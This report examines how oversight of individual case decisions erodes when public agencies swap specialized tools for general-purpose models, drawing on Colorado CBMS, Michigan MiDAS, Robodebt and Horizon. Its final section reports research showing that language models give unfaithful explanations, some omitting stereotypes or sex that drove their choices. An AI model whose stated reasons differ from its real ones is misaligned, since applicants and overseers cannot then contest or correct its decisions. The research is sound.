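# Keeping Oversight When Institutions Replace Specialized AI with General-Purpose Models

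## What specialized tools guaranteed and what is replacing them

Public bodies have used software for decades to help decide individual cases, such as who qualifies for a benefit or which report of child neglect an investigator should look at first. Most of this software has been specialized, meaning it was built or trained for one task, with fixed inputs and a fixed kind of output. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, institutions have begun to hand some of this work to general-purpose models. An outside company usually trains such a model on very broad material, and the user directs it to a task with written instructions. The checks on the older tools depended on the task, the inputs and the kind of output being fixed.

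A hypothetical benefits office receives more applications than its staff can examine closely. For years it has used a scoring tool that weights twelve facts from the application form and returns a number from 1 to 20. Applications scoring above 15 go to a caseworker for closer review, and a supervisor has to approve every refusal. Then the tool's licence runs out, and the office has its caseworkers paste each application into a chatbot instead. Following a standing instruction, the chatbot writes a paragraph judging whether the file needs closer review and explaining why.

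Outsiders could rely on three properties of the old process, which we call oversight guarantees. One was transparency, meaning that they could inspect its logic. An applicant's lawyer could obtain the list of weights and see that a missing payslip had added four points. The lawyer can also read the chatbot's instruction, but it does not determine how much a missing payslip counts. That depends on an enormous set of numbers inside the model, which nobody can interpret as reasons.

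Specialized tools also guaranteed an audit trail, a stored record from which a third party can reconstruct how a decision was made. The scoring tool kept a short record of twelve inputs, a score, a date and the version of the weights. An auditor who entered the same inputs again got the same score. The chatbot may produce a different paragraph the second time, and the original conversation may be stored only in one caseworker's account or may not have been saved at all.

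Human sign-off, which requires a named official to approve an output before it takes effect, formally remains in place when a general-purpose model replaces a specialized tool. The supervisor still signs the refusals, but she now reviews a fluent argument instead of a bare number, and she may not check it as carefully.

A guarantee in this sense helps outsiders find out whether a tool's decisions are sound. The old tool may still have decided badly, because a tool with all three guarantees can make wrong decisions for years, even when outsiders can see them.

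### Five types of system

How much the office loses depends on what kind of tool it gave up. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that governments call AI into five types. They draw a line between two types only where the technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do. (Whether a predictive model is a random forest or a support vector machine makes no such difference, so the typology ignores it.)

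In a hand-coded system, such as Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits, people write the decision rules themselves. An inspector can find a rule in the code and compare it with the statute. This is useful because such platforms have typically failed when programmers coded rules wrongly. But thousands of rules can interact in ways that no one can keep in mind, and a rule can look neutral and still discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. An inspector could miss that harm when reading the code but would find it in the case data.

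A glass-box system learns its rules from past cases, but experts can read what it learned. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a family by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. An inspector can look up the weights, see which facts push scores higher, and work out what score a family would have received if one fact had been different. The weights may reproduce old injustices in the county's records, but in a form that inspectors can read.

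Black-box systems lack that legibility. Face recognition is a standard case, and the federal government has many examples. One is Customs and Border Protection's facial matching for airline check-in, which appears in the inventories that *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) analyses. An inspector cannot read why a neural network matched two faces and can only test the system from outside, by running many cases through it and comparing the error rates for different groups. Rystrøm and colleagues use a private-sector example, Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, which marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or sports. No single rule caused this, so an auditor had no rule to remove. Still, an organisation with a black-box tool has typically trained it for a specific task on data the organisation controls, and an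 inspector with the right authority can demand both the data and the model.

General-purpose systems take that away as well. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners with local regulations, using models from outside companies. Its answers included the false claim that employers may legally take a cut of their workers' tips. An inspector can put test questions to a system like this and read any instructions and documents the city supplied, but needs the cooperation of the model's provider to examine its training data or design.

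Agentic systems act as well as answer questions. They take a series of steps, which can include querying databases and using other software. Estonia's government chatbot, Bürokratt, is moving in this direction, with a language model that will fetch information from the state's data systems to handle complicated requests. In the United States, the health department's 2025 inventory lists several tools as "agentic", FedScoop reported. An inspector learns little about such a system by checking one finished output. The inspector needs to see the steps, and someone must be able to stop them while they are under way.

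Agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black boxes. An inspector therefore loses the ability to read a system's logic when an office adopts any black box, even one that isn't a chatbot. An office that replaces a glass-box score with a chatbot loses both the readable rule and control over how the model was built, while one that replaces a neural network it built itself loses only the control. Arguments about whether chatbots are "less transparent than the old system" often go wrong because nobody specifies which old system they mean.

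Rystrøm and colleagues call the loss of control externalisation. Training moves outside the institution because the provider picks the data, and design moves outside too. Evaluation often follows, although this isn't technically necessary, since the deployer (the institution that uses the model) could write its own tests from its own cases. The model's impressive results on general benchmarks make it tempting to rely on those instead of testing locally. Rystrøm and colleagues use MyCity as an example of the consequences.

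Government agencies bought software from outside vendors long before language models, and much of their software still comes from them. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) reports that contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed federal AI uses, among those whose agencies reported how they were developed. But an agency's relationship with the vendor is different when the product is a general-purpose model. A contractor who builds a scoring tool for one county works to that county's specification and usually on its records, and the county can write inspection into the contract. The provider of a general-purpose model didn't build it for any particular county. An agency can recover some of the lost control by choosing an open-weight model, whose files it can download and run on its own machines so that sensitive data stays there, although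 the model was still trained elsewhere.

The typology also exposes a weakness in the evidence on AI in government. Of 91 highly cited papers that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed, 50 gave too little detail to place the system in any of the five types. Only 11 studied general-purpose systems empirically, and none studied agentic ones. Black-box systems were the most common subject among the papers that could be classified, so findings about how officials treat "AI advice" may actually describe how they respond to a number.

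### Four kinds of swap

A swap is any change, planned or not, in which a general-purpose model takes over work that a specialized tool did. The simplest kind is full replacement, where an institution retires one system and starts another, as the hypothetical benefits office did. Public prosecutors in Buenos Aires did much the same when they moved from a specialized drafting tool to ChatGPT. Full replacement at least tends to have a date and a person who decided on it, so someone can ask for a comparison of the old and new systems at that point.

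An institution can also keep the old tool and put a general model on top. Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Estonia is adding a language model to direct how queries are handled. In the benefits office, the scoring tool would still produce its number, and the chatbot would use that number and the file to write a recommendation. The scoring tool's logic would stay readable, but it is harder to say whether it would still matter, because the supervisor may be acting on the chatbot's paragraph rather than the score kept in the file.

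Staff can make the switch on their own by quietly asking a chatbot instead of opening the official tool. More than three quarters of large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that compiles the federal AI inventory, as reported in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. These conversations may leave no official record, because under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether it does depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relies on the material in a decision.

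Nobody knows how common these quiet swaps are. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, provide indirect evidence. They ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. In 2021 the detector flagged almost nothing. By 2026 it flagged on average about 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones, though only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. This is decent evidence that model-written prose is reaching official publications, but weak evidence of quiet swaps, because the detector cannot distinguish authorised from unauthorised use and a caseworker's assessment of an application never appears in a public document.

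Finally, an institution that already uses a general model can switch to another, which then takes over whatever work the specialized tool once did. Institutions may have to switch for political reasons. The 2025 federal inventory named Anthropic's Claude 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the health department, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. A provider can also replace a model with a new version, and an office may not notice because the name on the screen stays the same.

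### How far the change has gone

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined reported uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) at 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The number of these uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Reported AI uses of all kinds at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110, so the generative share grew from about 6% to 25%. Of the 282 generative uses, 159 were still in initiation, acquisition or development. About 61% concerned internal support work such as writing and summarizing, and 15% concerned government services.

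Das and colleagues count 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory, up 69% from 2,133 in 2024; the 2023 inventory had 710. (Government Executive reported a 105% rise because it used an earlier 2024 count of 1,757.) Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported but had made no major change in what it used. Not every entry is a working system, either, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were in the pilot stage or earlier.

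Specialized tools are still in use. Das and colleagues report that in 2025 classical machine learning made up 70.2% of the science entries in the federal AI inventory, while generative AI made up 58.2% of the information technology entries and 57.8% of the human resources entries. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party rebuild of the government's file, has 56 entries for benefits processing, the work the invented office does. These totals exclude the Defense Department, which is exempt. The department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*.

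Everyday chatbot use is the hardest to find in these numbers. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency may report twenty common commercial uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports and sorting incoming email. The exception is any "high-impact" use, roughly one whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's Copilot in the separate file for collectively reported uses, which doesn't record what data each use involves or who oversees it. OMB also dropped a 2024 question on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, so the newest entries cannot show how often a person is still involved before an AI's output takes effect.

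The inventories' main weakness is that they count uses but rarely record what a use replaced. OMB's list of fields covers the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its vendor and its stage of development, but has no field for whatever did the work before. Tracing a replacement from one year to the next is laborious even for specialists. Das and colleagues matched entries by identifier, then by title and finally by hand, and could link only 1,332 of the 2024 entries to an entry in 2025. If the invented benefits office were federal, its scoring tool would appear as "retired" in one inventory, and the agency could leave it out after that. The chatbot would get its own row if the agency judged its work to be high-impact, but nothing would connect that row to the retired tool. Otherwise the chatbot might appear only as a tick beside "summarizing".

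## How earlier government system replacements lost their checks

The federal inventories contain little about replacements, so the best evidence on what happens to checks when a system is replaced comes from older cases that went badly enough to reach auditors and judges. Four are well documented: Colorado's public benefits system, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, the Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, and Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. None involved a language model. People wrote the rules and arithmetic in all four, which should have made the systems fairly easy to oversee.

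### Colorado's rewritten rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare. State programmers translated the benefit rules into tables, and an outside vendor, EDS, built the software that applied them. County caseworkers still reviewed each result and issued the final decision, so human sign-off formally remained.

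Colorado lost a check on the rules themselves. *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 paper by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, explains this loss through a distinction in American administrative law. An agency generally has to let the public comment before it makes a rule for everyone, and when it applies a rule to one person, it has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code has in effect made a new one, which then applies to thousands of people although nobody outside the agency has seen it. Someone who gets a wrong decision can't tell whether a caseworker entered a wrong fact or the software contains a wrong rule, so she doesn't know what to challenge.

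Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and homeless people can qualify for more food stamps. CBMS prompted the caseworker to pick the woman's living situation from a list and to enter whether she was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. If the software then did not classify her as homeless, the caseworker might have misunderstood the stay with her sister, a programmer might have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or the "beggar" answer might have determined the result.

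Between September 2004 and April 2007, the programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. In 2006, the state auditor reported at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. These percentages are much higher than the error rates for decisions partly because an application can contain an error that doesn't change the outcome. Citron estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in total.

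Citron argues that caseworkers didn't stop this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That is probably part of the reason, but her evidence also shows that caseworkers noticed errors and had no proper way to fix them. They entered fictitious data to make the software produce the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Entering false data might get a family the correct benefit, but it left the family's file inaccurate.

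The files were poor evidence. The designers of the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) could have included an audit trail but chose not to. The system could not produce a history of the decisions in a case, or even a list of the people whose benefits it had ended. Some applicants received notices that read only "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

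The failure was noticed quickly because it was so large. Colorado had launched the system statewide after piloting it for only twenty days in a few counties, and newspapers were covering the problems within weeks. A lawsuit followed the same year, then a consultant's review in 2005 and the state audit in 2006. Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million for food stamp processing errors in 2008, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Citron suspects that the wrong rules would have stayed hidden if the failure had been less dramatic.

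### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Colorado at least kept a caseworker at the end of the process, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to determine that people had committed fraud, with no caseworker involved. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013, according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The agency wanted MiDAS to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) recounts.

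MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same when they picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also stated that they had not meant to give false information. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal before the software demanded repayment, a penalty and interest. If they still didn't pay, it moved to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages. This account comes from a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead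 the agency.

Staff had previously been reluctant to make fraud findings. CSG, a consulting firm advising the agency, recommended that it "reverse" a culture in which staff considered such a finding too punitive. This reluctance probably worked as a safeguard, though it seems nobody had listed it as one. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment, and an examiner who thought that harsh had a reason to ask whether the claimant had simply made a mistake.

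CSG, however, proposed that MiDAS suggest decisions for examiners to review. An examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made it easier to agree with the software. The agency rejected even this weak human review and let MiDAS issue findings on its own, usually at night.

The agency also replaced its questionnaire with one that no longer gave claimants facts about the allegation or warned them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. It posted the form to the online account of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, after she had stopped claiming benefits. She did not answer, and the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and neglecting its letters, but that is weak evidence of fraud.

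Staff could also decide cases themselves, but they had to use the same decision rules as the software. The agency's records at least helped show whether a person or the software had acted. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log for her case had the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

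The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its final review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The disputed period covered cases against 49,910 people. Reviewers re-examined 62,784 fraud penalties that claimants had not appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. WKAR (2017) reported that the state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier, partial review.

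In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than the reversal rates suggest, and its main failure was to treat mistakes as fraud. The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the value of an investigator. But a 44% reversal rate is still terrible, and it suggests that adding a person to the process is not enough.

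Outsiders first noticed the number of cases. The agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, and by July 2015 an advocate for claimants was publicly calling the practice "robo-fraud" (Michigan Public, 2015). There had also been warnings inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch, when staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

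### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare agency also used mismatched income records to claim money back, with a calculation that was wrong for many people. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. Compliance officers had long treated a mismatch as a lead to follow up, and they could ask an employer for payroll records before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016, software spread the annual figure evenly across the year, and recipients had to explain any difference. If they didn't, the agency could base a debt on the average.

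Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then is out of work and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports zero income for each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. To clear herself, she would need payslips showing when she earned the money, sometimes from several years earlier.

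In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. An error rate would not capture the problem, because although some of these people may have owed something, the government had no legal basis for using averages alone to establish how much.

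Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that the law did not support this kind of averaging. From early 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected debts based on averages. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal them to a level where it would, so a win for one person did little for anyone else. The government conceded the legal point in a Federal Court case in November 2019, more than four years after the pilot began.

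### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The faults in the Post Office's Horizon system took much longer to expose. Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for certain losses at their branches. From 1999 the Post Office replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, built by ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. A subpostmaster who found a gap in the paper accounts could check the branch's own books. With Horizon she could print some reports, but Fujitsu held the detailed records that could reveal a software fault.

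Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors used Horizon data in cases against more than 900 people, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases. Many others paid supposed shortfalls with their own money. *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The decisive ruling came only in December 2019, about twenty years after the rollout began, when 555 claimants won the group action *Bates v Post Office*. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that software errors had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He concluded that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", though he did not calculate an overall error rate.

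English law had made such a finding harder to reach. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal the requirement, partly because it believed most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entry mistakes. Parliament did so, and from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in branches, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

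That presumption is reasonable in that, without it, a prosecutor might have to call an expert to vouch for every till receipt and phone record. But an accused subpostmaster could rebut it only with evidence of faults, and that evidence was held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was prosecuting her. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems and had in effect reversed the burden of proof, treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss that the defendant had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

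### How Michigan restored a check

A replacement can also improve a check, as one in Michigan did. In August 2015, the state replaced automatic fraud decisions with decisions by trained staff. An agency spokesman told Michigan Public that under the new process, staff investigate every suspected fraud and contact the claimant or the employer if they need more information.

Michigan also made the check difficult to remove again. The agency accepted the new practices in a court settlement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017), and the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Software can still flag a mismatch, but someone has to find further evidence before calling it fraud. Under MiDAS, the staff who decided cases had mostly applied the software's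 own rules by hand.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the year to September 2016, nearly all of it after the change, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. That figure covers every kind of dispute, probably includes some older decisions from a large backlog, and leaves out the many decisions that nobody appealed. Judges also learn facts at hearings that the agency never had. So the figure doesn't show that the new process failed, but there isn't good evidence of a dramatic success either.

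### Why the checks disappeared

Some of the lost checks were habits that nobody had turned into requirements for the new system. Michigan's examiners hesitated before accusing people, and Australian compliance officers could phone an employer. A contractor who builds exactly to specification can remove such a habit without anyone deciding to. In Colorado, the system was clearly required to follow benefits law, but apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that the code did. A 2005 auditor's report found that EDS had not assessed the risk that the system would break laws or regulations.

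Reviewers were also expensive, and agencies often counted on the savings from replacing their work to cover the cost of a new system. Citron reports that Florida cut its social services department's staff by 43% after automating benefits, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years of adopting its new system. Australia had handled about 20,000 income reviews a year before Robodebt, and by late 2016 the scheme was starting about that many every week. Having officers look into each mismatch at that pace would have required hiring far more of them, which would have consumed much of the expected savings. Michigan was also taking in money, and its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

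This makes it hard to restore a reviewer later, because once the savings are in the budget, bringing the reviewer back looks like a new expense, even though the office had always paid for one. Citron adds that staff who merely process a computer's answers may lose the skills needed to check them.

The most damaging change was that people had to prove the system wrong. Northern Express describes a Michigan claimant named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She divided each payment in half to report her weekly income, but her employer reported what she actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

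Even a claimant who knows what the accusation is may not be able to afford the evidence to rebut it. American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone partly by weighing the cost of an extra safeguard against its likely benefit. Citron points out that this works badly for software, because courts judge the benefit one case at a time. Paying an expert to read the code might cost far more than one person's food stamps are worth, so a court will probably refuse to require it. But if the expert found a wrong rule, correcting it would help everyone it applies to.

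Group lawsuits can solve this problem by spreading the cost, as they did for Horizon and Robodebt. In the Michigan case, the trial court refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, and only four remained by the final appeal. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, ruled that the two agency supervisors they were suing were not liable, because the procedures the four received had not violated clearly established law. Others had already won refunds through the earlier settlement and the agency's review. The ruling still shows that an agency can reverse tens of thousands of findings without a court holding any of its managers responsible.

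### How far these cases apply to language models

We can't tell from these four cases how often replacements lose their checks. We know about them because they failed on a huge scale and because journalists, lawyers and auditors kept investigating. Nobody has a list of all the government replacements made in the same years, and those that go smoothly rarely lead to a public inquiry. Smaller failures may be missing too, for the reason Citron gives about Colorado.

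The earlier systems also differed from chatbots. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they reviewed drew conclusions broader than the system studied could support, and it would be easy to repeat that mistake here. The causes of the lost checks probably still apply, since budgets create the pressure to spend less on reviewers, and an unwritten habit can disappear whatever the new software is. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed state agencies already experimenting with AI for benefits, including one that claimed its system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules.

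Errors may be harder to find and repair in a general-purpose model. A wrong rule in CBMS or MiDAS treated everyone in the same position alike, which helped produce the surge in cases that alerted people in Michigan. A model that handles similar applications differently from one day to the next could make as many mistakes without creating such an obvious pattern. When Colorado's programmers finally dealt with the unlawful limits on cancer patients, they could find the rule in a table and change it, but a model that learned the same mistake in training would have no such table.

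## Transparency: what can be inspected before and after

A tool that learns its weights from past cases can be almost as easy to read as Colorado's tables of rules, as long as the formula is simple. Suppose the benefits office's scoring tool used two facts instead of twelve, and estimated the probability that an application contains a serious error:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8a + 0.5b

Here *a* is 1 if a payslip is missing, *b* is 1 if the applicant moved house in the past year, and each is 0 otherwise. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x).

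An applicant with a missing payslip and a house move has log-odds of −2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.7, a probability of about 33%. With only the house move, her log-odds would be −1.5 (about 18%), and with only the missing payslip, −1.2 (about 23%). If the office sends every application above 25% for closer review, hers is sent only because both factors are present.

Her lawyer can use this to challenge the result in several ways. If the payslip was in the file all along, *a* should have been 0, and correcting it takes her below the threshold for review. The lawyer can also ask where the 0.8 came from, since caseworkers may have found more errors in files with missing payslips because they searched those files more thoroughly. Or the lawyer can argue that moving house shouldn't count at all, and anyone with the office's records can work out how many people would avoid review if that weight were zero.

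Even this formula is slightly harder to explain than it looks. A missing payslip always adds 0.8 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 15 percentage points for someone who has moved and by only 11 for someone who hasn't. An official who told everyone that it "adds 15 points" would be wrong about some of them, though anyone could catch the mistake by redoing the calculation.

### The same decision by prompt

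Now the office gives the job to a general-purpose model and instructs it to decide whether each application needs closer review, considering missing documents and recent changes of address. The instruction names the same two factors as before but doesn't specify a weight for either.

The office can still disclose quite a lot. It can name the model and its version, and publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each application. If the office's software looks up pages of the benefits manual and adds them to the prompt, the office can release those pages too. A lawyer might discover that one of them was out of date, which is as plain an error as a wrong rule in Colorado's tables.

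Test results are the closest substitute for the weights. The office could take 500 past applications, run each one with and without the payslip, and count how often the recommendation changes. If the model flagged 30% of the files without payslips and 22% of the same files with them, the average effect would be 8 percentage points. But a missing payslip might matter a lot in one kind of file and not at all in another, so an applicant can't tell from the average what happened in her case. To find out, the office would have to run her own file both ways many times, because a model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

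The office can't disclose a rule for weighing the facts, because even an open-weight model doesn't contain one that anybody can read. The office also can't disclose the training data, which the provider holds.

An institution that uses a general-purpose model may not be able to see the model's full reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI companies offer, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of this text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default.

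### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can usually give a fluent and relevant explanation of its verdict, but it generates that explanation like any other text, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it, and although one written before can influence the verdict, it may not mention other features of the file that also had an influence. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, so if an office requests reasons only when someone appeals, they may not fit the original verdict.

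Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the factors behind a decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that mattered, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. In its opening example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and assigns 74% to the woman. If her sex affected that number, an explanation that mentions only her problem-solving skills is incomplete. If those skills made no difference, the explanation is also unsound.

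Early experiments showed that models sometimes gave incomplete explanations. In one by Turpin and colleagues, described in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions on which a stereotype could influence the answer. They often justified the stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype. Such tests depend on leading a model into a mistake, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that they become uninformative as models get harder to fool.

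Mayne and colleagues tested instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might read a patient's profile, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in at most two facts and has to guess the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

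gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. An observer with the two-factor formula would predict every similar case correctly and score 100%.

The models' explanations of their own answers contain information, and more of it than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. For the leading models, the figure was about 7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures.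 When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again choosing to kill the men.

On the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person had a different education or occupation, while a difference in race, sex or age had almost no effect. An office that checked explanations only for hidden prejudice would therefore miss many of the misleading ones.

This is fairly good evidence for the benefits office, since the tasks also involved a short list of facts and a yes-or-no answer. The companies have since released newer models, but these may still have the problem, since the larger proprietary models in the study were not clearly more faithful than the smaller ones. The predictors were all AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human reader would learn.

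A refused applicant who is told that a document was missing wants to know whether supplying it will help. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a similar question on six small open models. Each model answered factual questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then named something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi asked again after adding either a sentence that supplied the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

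With three of the six models and four candidates to choose from, cases where only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant one did. There was no significant difference with the other three models, or when the first three had six candidates. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the candidate that the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. If these models are any guide, an applicant who gets her benefit after sending in a payslip can't be sure that the payslip was the reason.

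In about 32% of the specific rejections in a small pilot, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Larger models probably make this mistake less often. It is also the easiest mistake for an applicant to prove, since she only has to show where the fact appears in the profile.

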